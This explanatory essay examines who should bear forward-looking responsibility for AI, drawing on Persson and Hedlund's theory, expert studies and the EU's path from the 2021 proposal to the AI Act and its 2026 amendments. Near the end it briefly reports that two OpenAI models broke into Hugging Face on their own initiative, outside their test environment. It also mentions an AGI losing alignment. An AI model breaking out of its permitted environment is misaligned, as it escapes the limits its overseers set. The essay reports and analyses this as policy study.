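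Persson and Hedlund accept that "ought implies can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. This principle alone would excuse the claimant, who may know nothing about machine learning. But people can learn, and others can help them. If there are separate reasons for wanting her to have more responsibility, such as equality, her lack of ability doesn't justify leaving her out. Persson and Hedlund conclude that she may have a duty to learn more, and that people and institutions able to help her have a duty to do so. The company could explain how its system selects claims, the city could publish the error rates, and the state could pay for legal advice.

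Persson and Hedlund also consider the reverse principle, that "can implies ought". As a general rule it is absurd, especially for technology, where people can do many things they should not. But they think that if everyone agrees a task needs doing, it makes some sense to say that anyone who can help should, as long as nobody bears an unreasonable burden or gains unreasonable influence.

A duty to study AI is a lot to ask of someone who has just lost her income. Persson and Hedlund do not say who should act first, but their principle suggests that the company and the authorities have to help the claimant before they can expect much from her, because she cannot have the larger responsibility until she has the ability to fulfil it.

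In practice, institutions often make people responsible for decisions they have little influence over. One common safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an AI system's proposed decisions and takes responsibility for them. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this person must understand how the system works, know the relevant moral and legal considerations, and have enough time to apply them. If nobody can tell why a system reached a result, the reviewer cannot justify it. A caseworker who has to approve hundreds of fraud warnings a day is formally responsible for those decisions but has almost no influence over them, and is a convenient person to blame.

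Consumers are in a similar position. Persson and Hedlund ask whether people should avoid applications that sell their data to questionable businesses, and mention that some may have to pay more for products from companies that do not use biased algorithms. These choices take time or money, and one person's choice changes very little. The claimant has no such choice, because the city picked the system for her. Unless users can act together, they could easily take on a burden without gaining any power.

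### What do people who work with AI think?

In an interview study published in January 2025, Hedlund and Persson asked people with influence over AI how to divide forward-looking responsibility for it. They used the word "expert" broadly, interviewing people at research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. The interviews were qualitative, so they can show how such people reason but not how common each opinion is.

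The respondents' views differed, but they treated influence as an important reason for people to take responsibility. This reverses Persson and Hedlund's 2021 argument that people who receive responsibility should gain influence. The respondents' rule is easier to apply and stops powerful people from avoiding their duties, but on its own it would leave power where it already is. The respondents were also chosen for their influence, so this view is natural for them, and interviews with people whom AI systems have harmed might have produced a different one.

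Hedlund and Persson also found that several respondents thought about responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would require. This is useful because "The company must compare error rates for immigrants and other claimants before each sale" is easier to check than "The company is responsible for fairness." Persson and Hedlund had suggested in 2021 that assignments of responsibility might need more specific goals to be effective.

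Engineers lower down the AI supply chain may feel less responsible for the harm their systems could cause. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Guidelines on responsible AI call for engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm, but these engineers often did not see this as their job. They build systems from existing software modules, which many people work on before anyone sells a finished product. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, reviewed the literature and listed four common barriers to responsible work: this modularity, a lack of power to act, organisational culture and the belief that technology is neutral.

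Basic researchers are further still from the finished product. For *Elusive technologies, elusive responsibilities*, Burema, Jacobs and Rozborski (2023) held focus groups with 21 of them at a German research cluster, because the consequences of basic research are especially uncertain. A researcher might develop facial recognition for medicine, for example, and others might use it for surveillance. Such researchers may have great technical ability but little control over how their work is eventually used, so they would have more responsibility if it were based on ability than if it were based on influence.

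The focus group findings call for some caution because Burema and colleagues worked at the same cluster as their respondents, and some doctoral students had to discuss their responsibilities in front of senior colleagues. Burema and colleagues also review interviews by Orr and Davis, in which AI practitioners could easily see how their work might harm society but found it much harder to say who was responsible. If that is typical, teaching engineers about possible harms will not be enough, and someone will also have to decide which of them must act.

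### Should the people at risk share the responsibility?

Most experts in a recent study would give the people at risk only a small share of the responsibility. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them reconsider their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ones. For each of 24 risks, the experts rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups on a five-point scale. AI users and affected members of the public had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, but affected members of the public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility for most of them. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies.

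One expert argued that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, so making them responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Persson and Hedlund have the opposite worry, that relieving people of responsibility could silence them. Both dangers are real, and the scores do not show which is worse. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so people with little power were likely to score low, whatever the experts thought about their right to a say.

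Saeri and colleagues do give a good reason for including non-experts: the groups most responsible for reducing the risks are not the ones most likely to suffer from them. Developers who slow down to make a system safer bear the losses themselves, while most of the benefit goes to others. The people at risk have a stronger motive to press for safety, even if they cannot write the code.

Experts may also weigh the benefits differently from the public. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and compared their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public. The top three harms chosen by both groups were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But only 9% of the researchers thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The comparison is rough,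 since the researchers came from many countries and most of those invited did not reply. Still, it suggests that experts who guided AI alone would probably accept risks that many citizens would not.

Buddeberg gives vulnerable people a larger part than Persson and Hedlund do. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who holds that everyone shares a responsibility to identify common problems, discuss them and make sure that somebody deals with them. She also uses the political theorist Iris Marion Young's argument that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, according to their position and power. This includes the victims, who know the injustice firsthand and have the strongest reasons to end it.

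Buddeberg applies this to data annotators, who prepare training data for AI systems. Many, for instance in East Africa and South-East Asia, work very long hours on short contracts for poor pay. In her account, they can gain influence together, without waiting for somebody to grant it, by forming trade unions across borders and showing the public how much AI depends on human labour. This fills a gap left by Persson and Hedlund, who explain why powerful people ought to share their influence but not what would make them do it.

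However, the risk to the annotators is a serious objection. Their employers can easily replace them, so an annotator who organises a protest risks far more than an engineer who asks for a bias test. Young accepted that victims often depend on the support of people with more power. Those people should take the first risks, and an annotator who keeps quiet to protect her job has not failed in her responsibility.

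## Whom did the EU make responsible when it drafted its AI rules?

The European Union (EU) gave most of the duties to the people and companies that develop AI. Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, traced how this happened through 16 documents dating from May 2016 to April 2021. Seven came from the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, five from the European Parliament, and four from expert groups. Three of those four came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which the Commission set up in 2018 and which wrote ethics guidelines. Hedlund considers the Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI law the most important document.

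Hedlund looked for passages about the risks of AI and noted who was obliged to do what. She then chose three subjects that matched parts of her theory. Building ethics into AI systems illustrates responsibility for remedying harm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities or beyond, illustrates responsibility for preventing harm. Competition is a norm that affects both kinds of responsibility. Because she picked the subjects this way, the study is better evidence of how the EU reasoned about them than of how much they mattered compared with other subjects. It also leaves out the EU's separate laws on digital platforms, which use the recommender algorithms that worry Hedlund and Persson.

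### Contribution, benefit and position

In this study Hedlund uses three grounds to choose among the many people who can influence AI.

Contribution makes those who helped cause a problem responsible for fixing it. For AI, that could be anyone from a single developer to a big technology company, in proportion to how much their work added to harms such as biased decisions. Benefit makes those who gain from an activity responsible for its bad effects, so developers who would profit from AGI would have to deal with its dangers. Position, which Hedlund and Persson also used as a ground for making AI experts responsible, gives the task to whoever is well placed to act. The Commission reasoned this way in its 2020 White Paper on AI, which assigned each duty to the actor "best placed" to address the risk, meaning the developer during development.

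Hedlund thinks position is the most efficient ground for assigning responsibility, because it gives the task to someone who can do it. Contribution requires proof of who caused what, and benefit requires an estimate of profits that may lie far in the future. But position is also potentially the most controversial ground, since it needs no connection between the responsible person and the problem, so a careful company might have to fix what a careless one caused. Hedlund replies by drawing on Iris Marion Young's idea of shared responsibility for unjust systems, and on Young's view that solidarity is a further reason to act. Hedlund adds that it can be fairer to choose a less capable person if the task would burden the most capable one too heavily.

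She also worries that assigning responsibility by position favours the powerful. A few companies are best placed to act because they already have the staff and the money, and responsibility tends to bring more influence. The other two grounds do not avoid this, because in AI they often make the same technical experts responsible. They could still help decide who pays. Investors profit from AI but cannot repair an algorithm, so a government could assign the work according to position and the cost according to benefit.

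### Whose ethics go into the design?

AI HLEG's final guidelines of April 2019 recommended ethics by design, which means building ethical norms into the algorithms and architecture of an AI system. The Commission's 2021 proposal made providers, designers and developers responsible for protecting safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, would also have to keep monitoring its risks after selling it.

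Some of these duties burden developers, who must be able to trace the data and processes behind a model but lack good tools for this. But Hedlund argues that the broader duty to make AI ethical also gives designers power, because they have to decide what the ethical norms mean in practice. A few big companies dominate the industry, and 91.7% of software developers were men in a 2021 survey she cites. She wants the public to discuss which values go into the technology. She adds that even a perfectly designed system can damage the environment or serve an unethical business.

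She also considers the reasonable objection that engineers have always built value judgements into technology, and that ethics by design at least makes them explicit. That is an improvement only if people outside the company can see and challenge the judgements.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out seven requirements, including privacy, fairness and human oversight, and the expert group received more than 500 comments on its draft. However, the list leaves open what to do when these values conflict. Hedlund mentions that larger datasets can reduce bias but may invade privacy. To check whether a recruitment system treats ethnic groups equally, for example, a company may need to know the applicants' ethnicity.

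Lund University raised a similar problem in its response to the Commission's proposal. Axhamn wrote the response, *Yttrande över Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler* (2021), with help from Hedlund and five other colleagues, and the vice-chancellor signed it. It supports strict rules for risky uses and few rules for harmless ones, but warns that requiring complete and error-free training data could encourage companies to collect more sensitive information. Five years later, lawmakers settled part of this conflict with amendments that, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Elected politicians made that decision, as Hedlund wanted for such questions.

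### How AGI dropped out of the process

From the start, the Commission did not want to discuss AGI. In 2017 it said it would deal with concrete problems, not speculative ones. At a Commission workshop, several member states complained that debates about dystopian uses such as killer robots were holding back beneficial AI.

The expert group, AI HLEG, still raised the subject in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018. It listed self-improving AGI among several long-term concerns, possibilities that were perhaps very unlikely but could do great harm. It recommended keeping them in mind and investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. The members could not agree on how serious they were and asked the public for its opinion.

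Hedlund quotes a warning from a footnote in the draft that such technology could make it harder to keep responsibility with humans. That footnote is about artificial moral agents, machines that would form moral judgements and act on them. The footnote on AGI would have suited her argument better. In it, the group warned that an AGI able to improve itself might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in, which means ethics by design could fail for the systems where failure would do the most harm.

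The final version toned this down. The group still recommended keeping long-term concerns in view, but noted in a footnote that only some members counted AGI among these concerns and that many others thought it unrealistic. The White Paper defined high-risk AI through existing uses such as recruitment and face recognition. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission covered situations it could reasonably anticipate in the near future, though it also promised a "future-proof" definition of AI.

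Hedlund mainly blames politicians, who prefer problems they can influence before the next election. She also suspects that companies, which were well represented in the process, preferred to discuss their current products. Both explanations are plausible, but published documents rarely show who asked for a deletion.

Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the group for *No red lines*. They counted 26 representatives of companies and industry associations among its 52 members. Their account supports Hedlund's suspicion in one case. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had to define "red lines", uses of AI that the EU should never accept. Industry members pressed to remove the term, and the final text does not contain it.

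Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section on long-term risks stayed in. Their account seems to rely heavily on Metzinger, who wanted to keep the section, so it may be one-sided. If it is right, two academics did more to reduce AGI to a footnote than any politician or company. Hedlund's explanation fits the Commission better, since the Commission had rejected the subject before the expert group existed.

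### Is a small chance of disaster enough?

Hedlund argues that the EU should have taken AGI seriously even if it was extremely unlikely, because an AI far more capable than humans could wipe them out. Developers would also have to work out how to align its goals with human values before it existed, since afterwards might be too late.

This argument doesn't establish how much effort to spend, and governments cannot prepare fully for every improbable disaster. But Hedlund asked only that a law meant to be future-proof consider the possibility. She also no longer needs to assume that the probability is low, because the leaders of several AI companies now expect AGI within a few years.

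Developers could be responsible for the safety of AGI on all three of Hedlund's grounds, because they have the necessary skills, contributed to the technology and may profit from it. She nevertheless thinks that regulating a threat to human existence could be a job for policymakers, who might ban the development of AGI or pay for research on making it safe. She has doubts about both options, because governments would struggle to check whether everyone obeyed a ban, and developers without public money could carry on without any concern for safety.

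Hedlund therefore wants regulation combined with responsibility as a virtue, a lasting willingness to take responsibility because it is the right thing to do. She follows the philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, who argues that willing people are more likely to fulfil their duties. Virtue can help where the law is slow or vague, for instance when an engineer notices a danger that no rule covers. It does much less to stop developers from secretly breaking a ban, because those who would do so are probably also the hardest to make virtuous. Hedlund says little about how anyone would cultivate the virtue, and working for a company that rewards speed may well cause people to lose it.

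### Ethics as a competitive advantage

Throughout the documents, safety and ethics come first as long as they do not hold back innovation. In 2016, a study for Parliament said cautiously that Europe "could" become the global leader in AI. The following year, the Commission wrote that no measure should stifle innovation. In 2019, AI HLEG proposed "responsible competitiveness", and the Commission came to present ethics as something that would help Europe to lead. Hedlund contrasts this use of ethics as a selling point with the long dispute over biotechnology patents, in which the EU brought in ethics to calm the public.

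Hedlund concludes that ethics and responsibility had become a means to competition. Nobody had asked what kind of society people wanted and whether AI would help create it.

The language of the documents is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Much of the EU's power to regulate products comes from its task of running a single market, so its officials have to give market reasons even for rules they support on other grounds. In Lund's own response, for example, Axhamn and his colleagues wrote that common rules could strengthen the EU's competitiveness, worried about putting European developers at a disadvantage, and did not mention AGI. It would be a mistake to infer that Hedlund, who helped with the text, puts competition first or thinks AGI unimportant. The same response also asked the EU to consider banning more uses of AI.

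The fate of the red lines is better evidence, though it is mixed. Metzinger's list included the scoring of citizens and AI systems that hide what they are. The voluntary guidelines did not make either non-negotiable. But the Commission's 2021 proposal classed social scoring by governments as an unacceptable risk, and since August 2026 chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are machines, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Industry therefore won the argument over the voluntary guidelines but lost part of it when the EU wrote binding law.

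Competition can also discourage people from looking for harm. Engineers who expect blame for every fault they find have a reason not to investigate. Hedlund cites a proposal by Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand for a kind of insurance against the risks of innovation, which would make it cheaper to learn about failures and prevent the next one. Such insurance would suit the duty to investigate that she and Persson assign to AI experts, although the insurer would have to make sure that companies did not become careless.

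### From the proposal to the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it has made Hedlund's finding on AGI out of date, at least in substance. The Act contains duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter duties for the most advanced ones, which may pose "systemic risks". According to Xinhua, providers of the most advanced models must deal with risks that include loss of human control. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such category. Parliament and the member states added it during negotiations, when systems like ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI a present concern. Politicians acted on a risk they had once avoided addressing, but only after it came close, so Hedlund's point about short horizons still partly holds.

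In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted under the lead of independent experts, to help companies meet these duties. The code also covers loss of control, but it lets each company set and justify its own criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. This supports Hedlund's finding on ethics by design, because the EU has again identified the problem but left a central value judgement to the developers, although regulators can now question that judgement.

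Like the White Paper, the Act assigns responsibility according to an actor's position. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* examines how the law divides duties between the companies that provide a model and those that fine-tune it, build it into products or use it. That division matters because a company that adapts a model often cannot see how the provider trained it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. However, the evaluation unit had only 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

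Regulators also still depend on companies for information. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own initiative, outside their test environment. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

Days before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act for the first time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the amending regulation's official title, which says the aim is to simplify the rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the regulation also aims to reduce the regulatory burden. The main change postponed the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside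 regulated products.

The delay seems to support Hedlund's view well that ethics gives way when it becomes costly, but it also had a practical reason. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have technical standards, which turn legal requirements into working procedures, before the rules applied. The amendments also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, so not all of them were concessions to industry.

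The delay has also reversed the priorities Hedlund found. In 2022 she criticised the EU for concentrating on present harms and ignoring distant ones. Now the duty to address loss of human control is enforceable, but the high-risk rules, which are meant to protect job applicants from unfair treatment by recruitment systems, do not apply until December 2027. Even then, much will depend on national regulators. Yicai reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

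The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report suspected violations. Hedlund's virtuous expert could use it to raise a concern, but only about something that might break the law.
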